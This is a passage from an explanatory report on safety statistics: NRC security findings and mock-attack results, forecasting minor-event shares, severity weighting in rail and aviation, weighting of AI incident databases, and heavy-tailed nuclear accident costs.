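The two higher findings were both violations on the enforcement scale, which the NRC uses for cases that its colours can't handle, such as deliberate violations or ones that hinder its oversight. All 57 findings that received a colour were green, but the underlying rate of findings above green could still be well above zero. Outsiders can't check how serious the two violations were, because the NRC keeps the details of individual findings secret so that attackers can't use them.

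### Mock attacks at the same sites

The NRC also tests security more directly by staging attacks. Inspectors study a site's defences and design scenarios to exploit possible weaknesses, with help from members of US special operations forces. A mock attack team then tries to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or spent fuel, while a security force tries to stop it. Both sides use simulated weapons.

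In 2025 the NRC completed 33 of these exercises. It rated 30 effective, meaning the site carried out its approved defence plan successfully. It rated one marginal because the guards prevented the loss of a complete set of critical equipment, but only after the attackers had simulated destroying part of it. It rated the other two ineffective because the site failed to show that it could carry out its plan.

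The findings and the exercises measure different things. The minor share is the proportion of lapses identified by inspectors that ranked low. Of the 61 findings at power plants, 41 concerned cybersecurity rather than armed attackers. The exercises have a known number of attempts, which measures exposure, so they give a failure rate of 2 in 33, or 6.1%.

The grading scale almost completely hides these failures. From 2018 through 2025 the NRC rated eight exercises ineffective, and all eight led only to green findings. A site could therefore raise the national share of minor findings by failing a simulated assault. The green grades may be justified, because the NRC has sites take temporary measures when an exercise exposes a significant weakness. But a reader who wants to know whether guards can stop an attack will learn far more from the exercise results than from the 96.9%.

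There were so few exercises that the exact 95% interval for the rate of ineffective ones runs from 0.7% to 20.2%. Even that is too narrow, because inspectors normally run two exercises per site, and the same guards using the same plan tend to produce the same result. The chance that a real attack would succeed could also be higher or lower than 6.1%, because the scenarios target weaknesses, which makes the exercises harder for the guards, but the sites know that inspectors are coming, which makes them easier.

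Whether inconclusive results are counted can reverse a trend. In 2024 the NRC rated 34 of 38 exercises effective and four indeterminate, meaning that a problem with the exercise made it impossible to tell who would have won. The effective share rose from 89.5% in 2024 to 90.9% in 2025 if those four count in the total, but fell from 100% to 90.9% if they don't.

The series will also become harder to compare after 2028, when the NRC plans to stop running these exercises and instead observe a single one run by the company.

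### Forecasting next year's share

A forecast helps readers avoid over-interpreting the figure. If they know that anything from 94% to 100% would be normal, they won't take 95% as bad news or 99% as progress.

The forecast has to allow for two kinds of uncertainty. Nobody knows the true chance that a finding will be a higher one, and even if somebody did, the number of higher findings in any year would vary by luck. A *beta-binomial* forecast accounts for both.

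It begins with a *beta distribution*, a curve that describes how plausible each possible value of the unknown chance is. Two numbers, $a$ and $b$, determine its shape and work like tallies of higher and low findings. Setting both to 1 before seeing any data treats every chance from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. Each higher finding adds 1 to $a$, and each low finding adds 1 to $b$. The years 2021 through 2025 had 15 higher findings and 546 low ones, so $a = 16$ and $b = 547$. The average of the curve is $a/(a+b)$, or 2.8%.

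Now suppose that inspectors make $n = 64$ findings next year, as in 2025. The chance that the first is low is 547/563. If it is low, $b$ goes up by one and the chance that the second is also low becomes 548/564, and so on. Multiplying the 64 fractions gives the probability that there will be no higher findings at all:

$$P(0) = \frac{547}{563} \times \frac{548}{564} \times \dots \times \frac{610}{626} \approx 0.174$$

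Each further probability follows from the one before it, which makes the calculation easy in a spreadsheet:

$$P(k+1) = P(k) \times \frac{(n-k)(a+k)}{(k+1)(b+n-k-1)}$$

The chance is 17% for no higher findings, 29% for one, 26% for two, 16% for three and 8% for four, which adds up to about 96%. The forecast for the minor share is therefore 97.2%, with a range from 93.8% (four higher findings among 64) to 100% (none).

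Using only the counts from 2021 through 2024, the same method predicts 1.8 higher-severity findings among the 64 in 2025, close to the actual count of two.

The forecast's weak point is that it assumes the underlying chance is the same every year. In 2022 there were seven higher findings, and a forecast based on the other four years gives only about a 5% chance of seven or more. One such year in five could be luck, but it's a reason for caution. A simple remedy is to give past findings less weight. Counting each as half a finding extends the range for next year to as many as five higher findings, or a minor share of 92.2%.

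The NRC's 2026 changes to the system are a bigger problem. A stricter screen removes some low-significance findings from the record, and the agency is also cutting routine security inspections at a typical site by 48%, from 287 to 149 hours a year. The two changes require different adjustments.

An analyst can adjust for a new reporting threshold by restating the past counts as if the threshold had always applied. The number of low findings the screen will remove is unknown, so this example assumes half. The 546 low findings then become 273, the 15 higher ones stay, and $b$ drops to 274. To adjust for less inspection, the analyst can reduce $n$. If inspectors find proportionally fewer faults of both kinds, the expected share stays the same, but the forecast becomes less precise.

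| Scenario | Findings expected | Forecast minor share | Range with at least 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change from 2025 | 64 | 97.2% | 93.8% to 100% |
| Screen removes half of the low findings | 33 | 94.5% | 87.9% to 100% |
| Inspection falls by 48% | 33 | 97.2% | 90.9% to 100% |
| Both changes | 17 | 94.5% | 82.4% to 100% |

Both changes took effect partway through 2026, so the share for that year should fall between those in the first and last rows. In 2027, the first full year under the new rules, a share of 83% would not be alarming. A share of 100% would not be good evidence that security had improved, because with about 17 findings there's a 39% chance of no higher-severity findings even if security stays the same.

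The assumption about inspection hours could be wrong in either direction. The NRC wants inspectors to concentrate on the most important risks, and if they manage to, they'll miss mostly low-significance findings and the minor share will fall further. But the NRC staff also warned that smaller inspections may miss some hidden problems. If those problems are mostly serious, the minor share will rise.

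The grades may also change. Safford (2026), in *Staff Requirements Memorandum SECY-25-0087*, records that NRC staff no longer need the commissioners' approval to change the process for grading findings. Staff had already proposed new grading rules for security. If staff adopt those rules, a forecaster would need a sample of old findings regraded under them, because rescaling the old counts would not be enough.

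### Why a minor share rises

If the share moves outside the forecast range, something has probably changed, but the share alone doesn't show what. A rise has four basic explanations: fewer severe events, more minor events, fuller reporting of minor events, or graders putting severe events in a lower grade.

An organisation can raise the minor share of its events in several ways, which take very different amounts of effort. Suppose it records 1,000 events, 950 of them minor, and wants to raise the share from 95% to 97%. It could prevent 21 of the 50 severe events, have or report 667 more minor ones, or regrade 20 severe events as minor.

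The counts per unit of exposure narrow the choice, and other evidence has to settle it.

| Explanation | Severe events per unit of exposure | Minor events per unit of exposure | Evidence that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer severe events | Fall | Steady | Independent measures of serious harm also fall |
| More minor events | Steady | Rise | Minor events that are hard to overlook also rise |
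| Fuller reporting | Steady | Rise | Minor events that are hard to overlook stay steady |
| Downgrading | Fall | Rise slightly | Blind regrading raises the grade of more new records than old ones |

Several of these can happen at once. For example, NRC findings above green fell 70% after 2015, partly because of revised security thresholds, which amount to downgrading by rule. But the NRC staff attribute much of the drop to modifications at the plants. The same pump failure gets a lower grade at a reactor with better backup equipment. This looks like downgrading in the records, even though the risk fell.

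Independent data suggest that at least part of the improvement was real. The performance indicators that companies submit fell outside the acceptable band 86% less often per year in 2015 through 2024 than in the previous 15 years, a drop that lenient inspectors can't have caused.

To tell whether minor events have become more common or are just being reported more fully, a reader needs a group of events that get recorded regardless of reporting habits. The NRC's self-revealing findings come close, and hospitals could use events that leave a record elsewhere, such as falls that lead to an X-ray. If reported falls double while X-rays after falls stay level, staff are probably reporting more of the harmless falls.

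### Whether more reporting means better safety

Howell and colleagues found that English hospitals that report a lot did not have clearly lower or higher death rates than the rest. Safety managers often welcome a rise in minor reports as a sign that staff feel free to speak up, while sceptics conclude that more is going wrong. If either view were generally right, the death rates should have differed clearly.

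That doesn't prove reporting is useless. An open culture and a high number of errors both produce more reports, so their effects on the comparison could cancel out. Death rates also depend heavily on how ill the patients were, so they measure safety only roughly. Reports can help a hospital fix problems even if the number of reports isn't useful for ranking hospitals.

The minor share isn't a good measure of reporting culture either, because underreporting can raise or lower it. In an organisation with 970 minor and 30 severe events, the share is 97%. If busy staff stop reporting half of the minor events, it falls to 94.2%. If frightened staff conceal 20 of the severe ones, it rises to 99%, which looks better even though the problem is more dangerous.

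Where inspectors produce the records, as in nuclear security, their effort has a similar effect. NRC inspectors made only 66 findings in 2021, during pandemic restrictions. The NRC suggested several causes, including less time on site, changed inspection methods, fewer operating plants and more mature security programmes, and said that no single one explained the decline. At six plants that year, limited drills replaced the full mock attacks.

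In 2022 inspectors largely returned to normal work and began routine cybersecurity inspections. Low findings rose from 64 to 133 and higher ones from two to seven, so the minor share was 95.0%, the lowest in the table. Security may have deteriorated that year, but it's at least as likely that inspectors found serious weaknesses they would have missed in 2021.

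## Weighting events by severity

The minor share doesn't change if a broken leg turns into a death, since neither counts as minor. To capture that difference, some safety agencies also calculate a severity-weighted total. They give each grade a severity weight, which says how many minor events one event of that grade counts for. The formula is the one for total harm, with these agreed weights in place of the actual harm per event, which agencies rarely know:

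$$W = \sum_g w_g n_g$$

Here $w_g$ is the weight of grade $g$, and $n_g$ is still the number of events in that grade. Dividing $W$ by the exposure gives the weighted total per flight, journey or working hour, so busy and quiet years can be compared.

### Where the weights come from

The British rail industry uses a measure called fatalities and weighted injuries, in which each death counts as 1 and each injury counts as a fraction of a death. *GB mainline railway*, a glossary from the industry's safety body, the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), lists the current weights.

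| Outcome | Number equal to one death | Weight if an ordinary injury is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 1,000 |
| "Specified" injury to a worker, such as a broken arm or an amputation | 8 | 125 |
| Injury that sends a passenger or member of the public straight to hospital | 40 | 25 |
| Injury that keeps a worker off normal duties for more than seven days | 100 | 10 |
| Any other physical injury | 1,000 | 1 |

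Most cases of psychological shock count the same as an ordinary injury.

ORR's *Rail safety* (2025), from the Office of Rail and Road, which regulates the railways, provides real numbers to weight. In the year to March 2025, 11 passengers and members of the public died on the mainline network, 1,254 went straight to hospital, 5,611 had other injuries and 259 suffered shock. The weighted total is:

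$$11 + \frac{1254}{40} + \frac{5611}{1000} + \frac{259}{1000} \approx 48.2$$

Ordinary injuries were 79% of these 7,135 cases but only 12% of the weighted total, while deaths were 0.15% of the cases and 23% of the weighted total. People who went to hospital, mostly after slipping, tripping or falling, accounted for the remaining 65%. A reader who looked only at the deaths, or only at the share of cases that were minor, would have missed these hospital cases.

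The weighted total depends heavily on whose deaths it includes. ORR reports trespassers separately. Including them would add less than 2% to the number of cases but 40% to the weighted total, because 17 of them died.

The weights have also changed. Before January 2021, one death equalled 10 major injuries, 200 lesser injuries that sent a passenger to hospital, or 1,000 other injuries. According to RSSB's *Evaluating Safety through Fatalities Weighted Injuries* (2021), the industry changed the categories and weights mainly to match the national injury-reporting rules of 2013. A passenger who goes to hospital now counts as 1/40 of a death, instead of 1/10 for a major injury or 1/200 for a lesser one. If fewer than about 21% of hospital cases are major injuries, the new weights give those cases a higher total and make the same year look worse.

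RSSB's *The Weighting of Non-Fatal Injuries* describes a research project from 2007 and 2008 that aimed to give the weights a robust justification. But other bodies use different weights. The European Union's measure, defined in ERA's *Fatalities and weighted serious injuries (FWSIs)*, counts a serious injury as 0.1 of a death and leaves out minor injuries. ORR uses that measure to compare Britain with other European countries, according to its *Common safety indicators* (2026), so Britain's railway has two weighted totals.

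For road crashes, analysts usually estimate the average cost of a death and of an injury in each grade, then use the ratios between these costs as weights. If, hypothetically, a death costs £2 million and a slight injury £20,000, one death counts for 100 slight injuries. *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road*, from the British transport research company TRL, reviews the two main components of these costs, which are lost output (what the casualty would have produced) and willingness to pay (how much people would give up to reduce their risk). HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* describes a similar approach to workplace injuries. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace regulator, divides the total cost of each type of case by the number of new cases.

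An advantage of cost-based weights is that readers can check the reasoning behind them, but few will notice the technical choices they contain. For example, a death means decades of lost output and a slight injury perhaps a few days, so a lower discount rate for future income raises the weight of a death but barely changes that of a slight injury. The methods can also become outdated. TRL noted that the method for valuing lost output had not changed since 1993, and the one for willingness to pay since 1997.

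These choices also affect spending. When rail companies consider the cost of a safety measure, RSSB has them multiply the expected reduction in risk by the value of preventing a fatality. Under the current weights, preventing 1,000 bruises justifies as much spending as preventing one death.

### Weighting what could have happened

The railway and road schemes weight the harm that people suffered, which partly depends on luck. In 2024/25, 85 road collisions injured British rail workers, and RSSB said that only chance had prevented worse injuries or deaths in many of them. ORR therefore uses the weighted total alongside risk models, which also cover rare disasters that didn't happen that year.

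European aviation authorities consider potential severity when they weight events. The European Commission developed their scheme with the member states and the EU's aviation safety agency and set it out in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020). It has applied since 2021. Officials first identify the worst accident that an event was likely to lead to and give that accident a letter. Then they work out how close the event came to it. They add up the weights of the safety barriers that stopped the event or still stood in the way, and convert the sum into a score from 0 (no barriers left) to 9.

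| Worst likely accident | Barrier score 0 | Score 2 | Score 4 | Score 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: more than 100 deaths | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.001 |
| S: 20 to 100 deaths | 500,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 0.0005 |
| M: 2 to 19 deaths | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.0001 |
| I: one death | 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.00001 |
| E: injuries only | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.000001 |

The differences between the rows roughly follow the number of possible deaths. Each step in the barrier score divides the value by ten. The regulation cites no accident data for that factor of ten, so it is best to treat it as a convention.

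Suppose two airliners are on converging paths, and a pilot notices and turns away. The event gets a severity rating of X. The pilot's awareness (weight 2) prevented a collision, and three more barriers remained: the warning system (3), a last-moment recovery (1) and a final category that includes luck (1). The weights add up to 7, which gives a barrier score of 4 and a value of 100. If officials assume instead that the warning system would have failed, the weights add up to 4, which gives a barrier score of 2 and a value of 10,000. The scheme allows such assumptions when information is missing, so a single assumption can change an event's value a hundredfold.

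The scheme colours low-risk events green, and no green event has a value above 10. A near-collision in which only a last-second swerve prevented a crash gets a barrier score of 1 and a value of 100,000, even if nobody is hurt. That is more than the combined value of 9,999 green events, so a year in which 99.99% of events were green could get more than half of its weighted total from a single event.

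### How the weights can decide the result

The choice of weights can determine whether a year looks better or worse than the one before. In this invented example, exposure is the same in both years.

| | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Minor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 900 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Year 2 | 950 | 35 | 15 | 95% |

The minor share improves by five percentage points. The weighted total falls, stays the same or rises, depending on the weights:

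| Weights (minor / moderate / severe) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change | Part of year 1's total from severe events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 3 / 9 | 1,260 | 1,190 | −6% | 7% |
| 1 / 10 / 100 | 2,800 | 2,800 | 0% | 36% |
| 1 / 25 / 1,000 | 13,150 | 16,825 | +28% | 76% |
| 1 / 10 / 1,000 | 11,800 | 16,300 | +38% | 85% |

The third row uses the railway weights for an ordinary injury, a trip to hospital and a death.

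Year 2 had 55 fewer moderate events, 50 more minor ones and five more severe ones. For every 11 fewer moderate events, there were ten more minor ones and one more severe one. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a severe event is than a moderate one, which the counts don't measure.

The grades "minor", "moderate" and "severe" only rank events, so they don't show whether a severe event is three times or 300 times as bad as a moderate one. Analysts sometimes number the grades 1, 2 and 3 and report the average. That average is a total weighted by 1, 2 and 3, divided by the number of events, though it may look as if it needs no weights. In the example, it falls from 1.11 to 1.065, which looks like an improvement, but hardly anyone would defend those weights if they saw them written down.

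Using a single weight for each grade also treats every event in that grade as equally bad. HSE's category for non-fatal injuries with at least seven days off work can include both a sprained back and a permanent disability. If the injuries in that category get worse from one year to the next, the weighted total won't change.

Adding up different kinds of harm also requires a value judgement. The railway measure treats 1,000 ordinary cases of shock as equal to one death. People who accept that weighting for planning budgets may reject it as a description of how safe the railway was. A total can also stay level while one group becomes safer and another less safe. Choosing weights is harder for AI systems, because a leaked medical record, a wrongful arrest and a crash injury have no obvious common unit. It helps to show each kind of harm separately before adding anything up.

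Publishers can avoid most of these problems by printing the weights next to the number of events in each grade, so that readers who disagree with the weights can recalculate the total. Publishers should also try several plausible sets of weights and say whether the conclusion changes. Chenneour-Adams's *RIDDOR 2013 Injury definitions* explains that the rail industry's database makes this easy because it gives the weighted score under both the old and new injury definitions.

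### When the weights don't matter

Sometimes one year is better than another under every reasonable set of weights. To find out, count the events at or above each grade:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Minor or worse | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Moderate or worse | 100 | 50 |
| Severe | 10 | 15 |

If one year has lower numbers in some rows and higher numbers in none, it *dominates* the other: its weighted total is lower under every set of weights that increases with severity. The reason becomes clear if the total is written in terms of these cumulative counts, with $N_1$, $N_2$ and $N_3$ for the three rows:

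$$W = w_1 N_1 + (w_2 - w_1)N_2 + (w_3 - w_2)N_3$$

Every event adds the minor weight to the total. Events that are at least moderate also add the difference between the moderate and minor weights, and severe events further add the difference between the severe and moderate weights. All these amounts are positive, so the total falls when there are fewer events at or above each severity level.

Neither year in the example dominates, because year 2 has fewer events in the second row but more in the third. The change in the total is $-50(w_2 - w_1) + 5(w_3 - w_2)$, so year 2 is better only if the step from moderate to severe is less than ten times the step from minor to moderate. With weights of 1/10/100, the steps are 9 and 90, a ratio of exactly ten, so the total didn't change. With 40 moderate and ten severe events instead, year 2 would have dominated year 1, and the comparison would not have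 depended on the choice of weights.

The ranking of the two hypothetical plants from the start didn't depend on how much worse a severe event was than a minor one, because plant B dominates plant A.

The railway figures show why this test should account for exposure. Compared with the previous year, hospital cases among passengers and the public rose by 5%, other injuries rose by 9%, and deaths rose from at most five to 11. Because every grade got worse, the latest year has a higher weighted total for deaths and physical injuries under any set of weights. But passenger journeys rose by 7%, so deaths and hospital cases combined fell slightly per journey, and the latest year no longer looks worse under every set of weights. It still looks worse under most of them, since the weighted total per journey falls only if a death counts for just a few times as much as a hospital case. With so few deaths,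 much of the change could also be luck, and because accident losses are heavy-tailed, one bad derailment could outweigh everything else in a year.

The comparison can also fail if staff start recording more of the trivial events, because the first row rises and a year with fewer moderate and severe events no longer dominates. Where reporting habits have changed, it makes sense to start the comparison at the moderate grade.

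### Two attempts to weight AI incidents

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, borrowed techniques from disease surveillance. Part of their work covers 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies mostly on media reports. They gave each incident a weight based on its grade in the data:

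| Grade | Weight | Incidents | Weighted points | Part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1 | 33 | 33 | 18% |
| Minor | 3 | 39 | 117 | 65% |
| Substantial | 10 | 3 | 30 | 17% |
| Severe | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

They then compared each month's number of incidents with its weighted total. The correlation was 0.47, where 1 would mean that the two always rose and fell together, so the months with the most incidents were often not the ones with the most weighted harm. No month had more than four incidents, so a single substantial one could produce a peak. Over the whole period, though, the three substantial incidents contributed only 17% of the points, and most of the total came from incidents graded minor.

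The correlation is lower than expected from these weights alone. If incidents of different grades were scattered across the months at random, it would be about 0.8 (the average weight, 2.4, divided by the root-mean-square weight, 3.02). Either the more serious incidents happened to fall in quiet months, or the two series differ in some way other than the weights.

Abraham and colleagues also found that the monthly count had no clear trend (p = 0.775), while the weighted total rose slightly (p = 0.078). They suggest that incidents may be shifting towards higher impact even though their number is stable. The evidence for this is weak, because a rise that strong would appear about 8% of the time without any real trend, and another of their models found a statistically significant rise in the count itself.

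The grades are a bigger problem than the weights. They come from a field for impact on national security, which Abraham and colleagues acknowledge seems to capture regulatory or social impact more than physical harm. Two well-known fatal crashes, one with a Tesla in 2016 and one with an Uber test car in 2018, did not get the severe grade. The three substantial incidents were a case involving the Waze navigation app and a wildfire, allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software, and a Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian. Moving just the two fatal crashes to the severe grade would raise the total from 180 points to about 275, and they would then account for 36% of it.

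*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) looks for a method that doesn't need numerical weights. It analyses 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which grades each incident from 0 to 5 on ten kinds of harm, such as physical, financial and environmental. Each kind gets three grades, for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description. The paper treats the grades as ranks because the labels don't show that the steps between them are equal.

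The first measure scores each kind of harm by how far it leans towards the higher grades. For direct harm, malicious content scored highest (0.359) and environmental harm lowest (0.250). However, the score is the area under a curve that places the grades at equal intervals, so it again assumes equal steps between them. That area equals $(\bar{r} + 0.5)/6$, where $\bar{r}$ is the average grade. The score is therefore the average grade on a different scale, with the same implicit weights as any other average.

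The study's main measure builds on the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show how unequally a population shares its income. The Gini index summarises the curve in one number, from 0 if everyone has the same income to nearly 1 if one person has everything. A Lorenz zonoid extends the curve to several quantities at once, here the direct, indirect and inferred grades. The grades from 1 to 5 replace the people, and the number of incidents in each grade replaces income. A high index therefore means that most incidents have the same grade. It doesn't show how unequally harm falls on victims, or whether a few incidents cause most of it.

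Environmental harm had the highest index, 0.461, and malicious content had the lowest, 0.359. This order is almost the reverse of the ranking by severity. If every incident had the same grade for all three types of harm, the formula would give 0.462, so nearly all incidents must have had the same environmental grade. The severity score of 0.250 shows that this grade was 1, the lowest of the five. The index would have been as high if nearly all incidents had been graded 5, because the formula doesn't use the order of the grades.

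Giudici and colleagues warn that a high index doesn't by itself indicate greater severity, more frequent harm or more victims, but they suggest that the categories with the highest values may deserve closer examination. Environmental harm has a high value mostly because the tracker rarely recorded any serious environmental harm, so the index gives no reason to examine that category first. To find out whether a few AI incidents cause most of the damage, researchers would need an estimate of the harm each one caused, such as the number of people hurt or the money lost.

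## Estimating severe events too rare to appear in the data

The self-driving data that Abraham and colleagues weighted had no events in the severe grade. This can mean that such events hardly ever happen, or that nobody has watched long enough to see one. The length of the record helps distinguish these two explanations.

### What a count of zero shows

Suppose a hospital gives 30,000 doses of a drug through a new type of infusion pump and records no fatal overdose. If every dose independently carries the same risk $p$, the chance of getting through $n$ doses without a death is $(1-p)^n$. The highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which this chance is 5%:

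$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. For the pump, the upper bound is 3 in 30,000, or one death per 10,000 doses. (The binomial intervals used earlier leave 2.5% at each end instead of 5% at one end, which would make it 3.7 in 30,000.)

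The true risk may be far below this bound. But suppose 20 hospitals each give 30,000 doses through pumps that cause one death per 10,000 doses. On average, one of the 20 will record no deaths, and that hospital is the most likely to publish its figures.

All 57 of the NRC's coloured security findings from 2025 were green. By the same rule, the long-run rate of findings above green could still be as high as about 5%.

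All this assumes that somebody notices every death and attributes it to the pump. If staff do so with detection probability $d$, the chance that a dose leads to a *recorded* death is only $pd$. Putting $pd$ in place of $p$ gives a bound of $3/(nd)$:

| Detection probability | Highest risk compatible with no recorded deaths in 30,000 doses |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
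| 1% | 1 in 100 |
| Unknown | No bound |

The last row matters most in practice. A detector that catches nothing also produces a count of zero, so a zero from a detector of unknown quality is compatible with any level of risk. The same is true when AI developers search their logs and find nothing.

The hospital can test its reviewers by mixing 50 old cases in which a pump killed the patient into a pile of other files. Suppose the reviewers recognise 45 of them. An exact binomial calculation then gives 95% confidence that their detection probability is at least 80%. The bound on the risk becomes 3/(30,000 × 0.8), or 1 in 8,000. Each of the two steps has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined confidence is only 90%. The old cases may also be easier to recognise than new ones, because someone has already recognised them.

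The independence assumption can fail badly. If the 30,000 doses went through 30 pumps, and the danger is a manufacturing defect that would kill someone within a defective pump's first 1,000 doses, then the effective sample size is 30. The hospital can conclude only that fewer than about 10% of pumps have the defect.

For very rare disasters, the rule of three mostly shows how long a record without one would have to be to demonstrate that a safety target is met. *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) cites an international guideline that an operating reactor should suffer core damage no more than once in 10,000 years. Showing this only from a record without core damage would take 30,000 reactor-years, or about 316 years for the 95 reactors in the United States.

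### When a few events carry most of the loss

A bound on how often severe events happen leaves open how bad they are. For many kinds of accident, losses are heavy-tailed, and the usual model for them is the *Pareto distribution*. Above some minimum loss $u$, the chance that an event costs more than $x$ is:

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{u}{x}\right)^a$$

The number $a$ is the *tail exponent*. If $a$ is 1, losses above $10 million are ten times as common as losses above $100 million. If $a$ is 2, they are a hundred times as common. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail.

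For $a$ above 1, there is a simple formula for how much of the total loss comes from the largest events. The top fraction $f$ of events begins at the loss $x = u f^{-1/a}$. Events larger than $x$ account for $(x/u)^{1-a}$ of the expected total. Combining the two gives:

$$\text{share of the total from the top fraction } f = f^{(a-1)/a}$$

| Tail exponent | Share from the top 1% of events | Share from the top 20% |
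|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 34% |
| 2 | 10% | 45% |
| 1.16 | 53% | 80% |
| 1.05 | 80% | 93% |

An organisation that reports 99% minor events could match any of these rows, so the other 1% of events might cause a twentieth of the damage or four-fifths of it.

If $a$ is 1 or less, the formula fails because the average loss is mathematically infinite. Events become at most ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in size, so each increase adds at least as much to the average as the one before, and the total grows without limit.

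Any list of losses has a finite average, but that average tends to rise as the list gets longer. With an exponent of 0.55, a list ten times as long typically has an average more than six times as high. The average then mostly reflects the size of the largest accident so far. In most periods it will look reassuringly low, until a single accident makes it several times higher.

### The cost of nuclear accidents

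Nuclear power seems to be an example. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017) fitted a Pareto distribution to the costs of nuclear accidents and got an exponent between 0.5 and 0.6. Their companion paper, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016), describes a dataset of 216 events from 1952 to 2014, of which 104 cost at least $20 million. The events come from regulatory filings, archives and other published reports, and cover the whole fuel cycle, including mills and reprocessing plants. Costs include cleanup, evacuation, lost property and $6 million for each death.

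Chernobyl and Fukushima, two of the 216 events on the list, made up 84% of the total cost. On these figures, the average cost per event was about $2.3 billion, or about $0.4 billion without those two disasters.

The official severity scale obscures much of this gap. It stops at level 7, and each level is meant to be roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl and Fukushima would have to be rated between 10 and 11 to fit the relationship between level and cost in the rest of the data.

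The study also found that accidents costing more than $20 million had become much rarer since the 1970s, levelling off at about one a year worldwide. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the median cost fell by a factor of about 3.5, but the tail became heavier, so the worst accidents became more expensive. Someone watching only the small accidents would have seen the falling costs as progress.

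Wheatley and colleagues used the fitted curves to estimate a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years.

The first of several reasons to doubt these numbers is that the cost estimates are inconsistent. In the study's preprint, by Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), Chernobyl cost $32 billion. In a list the University of Sussex published the following year, in Hakner's *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say* (2016), it cost $259 billion, eight times as much.

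The revision changes the shares a lot but barely changes the exponent, which depends on how dozens of losses are spread out. In the preprint, the exponent was 0.55, based on 59 losses since 1980. Multiplying one of those losses by eight would lower the exponent only to about 0.54.

The preprint's choice of events is also open to criticism. Its list of the costliest accidents includes Rocky Flats, an American weapons plant. Two of the preprint's three authors later helped build a new database. When Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues described that database, they called it "improper and misleading" to count experimental and weapons sites among core-damage accidents at commercial plants. They also described their new data as much better than an earlier cost database by Sovacool.

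Sources may have skewed the older data too. The preprint relies partly on English-language newspaper articles and reports three times as many accidents per reactor-year in North America as in Western Europe.

Cost is an imperfect measure of danger. The third most expensive event, at $15.5 billion, was a 1995 leak of sodium coolant from a prototype reactor in Tsuruga, Japan, which released no radiation. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues note that accidents with little effect on safety can become very expensive through mismanagement, concealment and tighter regulation.

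Finally, operators modify plants after each major accident, so the next one happens in a different fleet. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers successfully use past losses to price risks that also change. That is a fair reason to use the data at all, but their forecasts leave out any improvements made since Fukushima, and they acknowledge "tremendous estimation uncertainty" in the preprint.

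Rose and Sweeting's *How safe is nuclear power?* (2016) also concluded that severe accidents are more likely than expected. Part of its data came from Sovacool, so it isn't independent confirmation.

The finding that a few accidents account for most of the total cost holds despite these objections, and the newer database supports it. The forecast of how often an accident on the scale of Fukushima will occur is much weaker because it relies on two or three extreme events.

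The average future cost is weaker still. The real average can't be infinite, because no accident can cost more than everything there is to lose, but it depends heavily on where the ceiling lies. Using an exponent of 0.55, the preprint gives these averages for accidents above $20 million:

| Largest possible accident | Average cost per accident |
|---|---|
| As costly as Fukushima | $1.5 billion |
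| Ten times as costly | $5.4 billion |
| A hundred times as costly | $20.5 billion |

The historical record can't tell a reader which row to use.

### Building an estimate from parts

Engineers estimate how often rare disasters will happen by splitting them into steps that happen often enough to measure. An *event tree* starts with a trigger and follows what happens as each safeguard works or fails. A *fault tree* works backwards from one failure, such as the loss of all emergency power, to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it.

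Take a hypothetical reactor that loses outside power once in 20 years. It has two emergency generators, each of which fails to start 1% of the time. If both fail, there is a 5% chance that the crew can't restore power before the core is damaged. If the generators fail independently, both fail once in 10,000 attempts, and the frequency of core damage is:

$$\frac{1}{20} \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{20} = \frac{1}{4{,}000{,}000} \text{ per year}$$

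Suppose that in one power loss out of 1,000, a flood disables both generators. The chance of losing both rises from 0.01% to about 0.11%, and core damage becomes 11 times as likely. The flood accounts for about 90% of that risk, but a shared cause like this is the part of the estimate an analyst is most likely to overlook.

The 2011 tsunami was a shared cause of this kind. It flooded both the Fukushima plant that melted down and Fukushima Daini, a four-reactor plant about 10 km to the south. According to Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, Daini escaped an accident partly because one outside power line survived.

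Nobody can prove that a tree includes every route to disaster. The same paper reports that 30% of the significant accident precursors in the United States between 2000 and 2010 were missing from the plants' own risk models. Specialists in these models answer that the method is sound but that many analyses leave out external hazards or periods when the reactor is shut down. A reader should therefore check what an estimate covers, because "one in four million per year" may include only the causes that the analysts considered.

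Analysts can also use trees to correct estimates from records, and vice versa. *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks* (Sornette and Ayoub, 2022) combined a large database of precursors with generic reactor models to estimate the risk of operating the world's plants.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen

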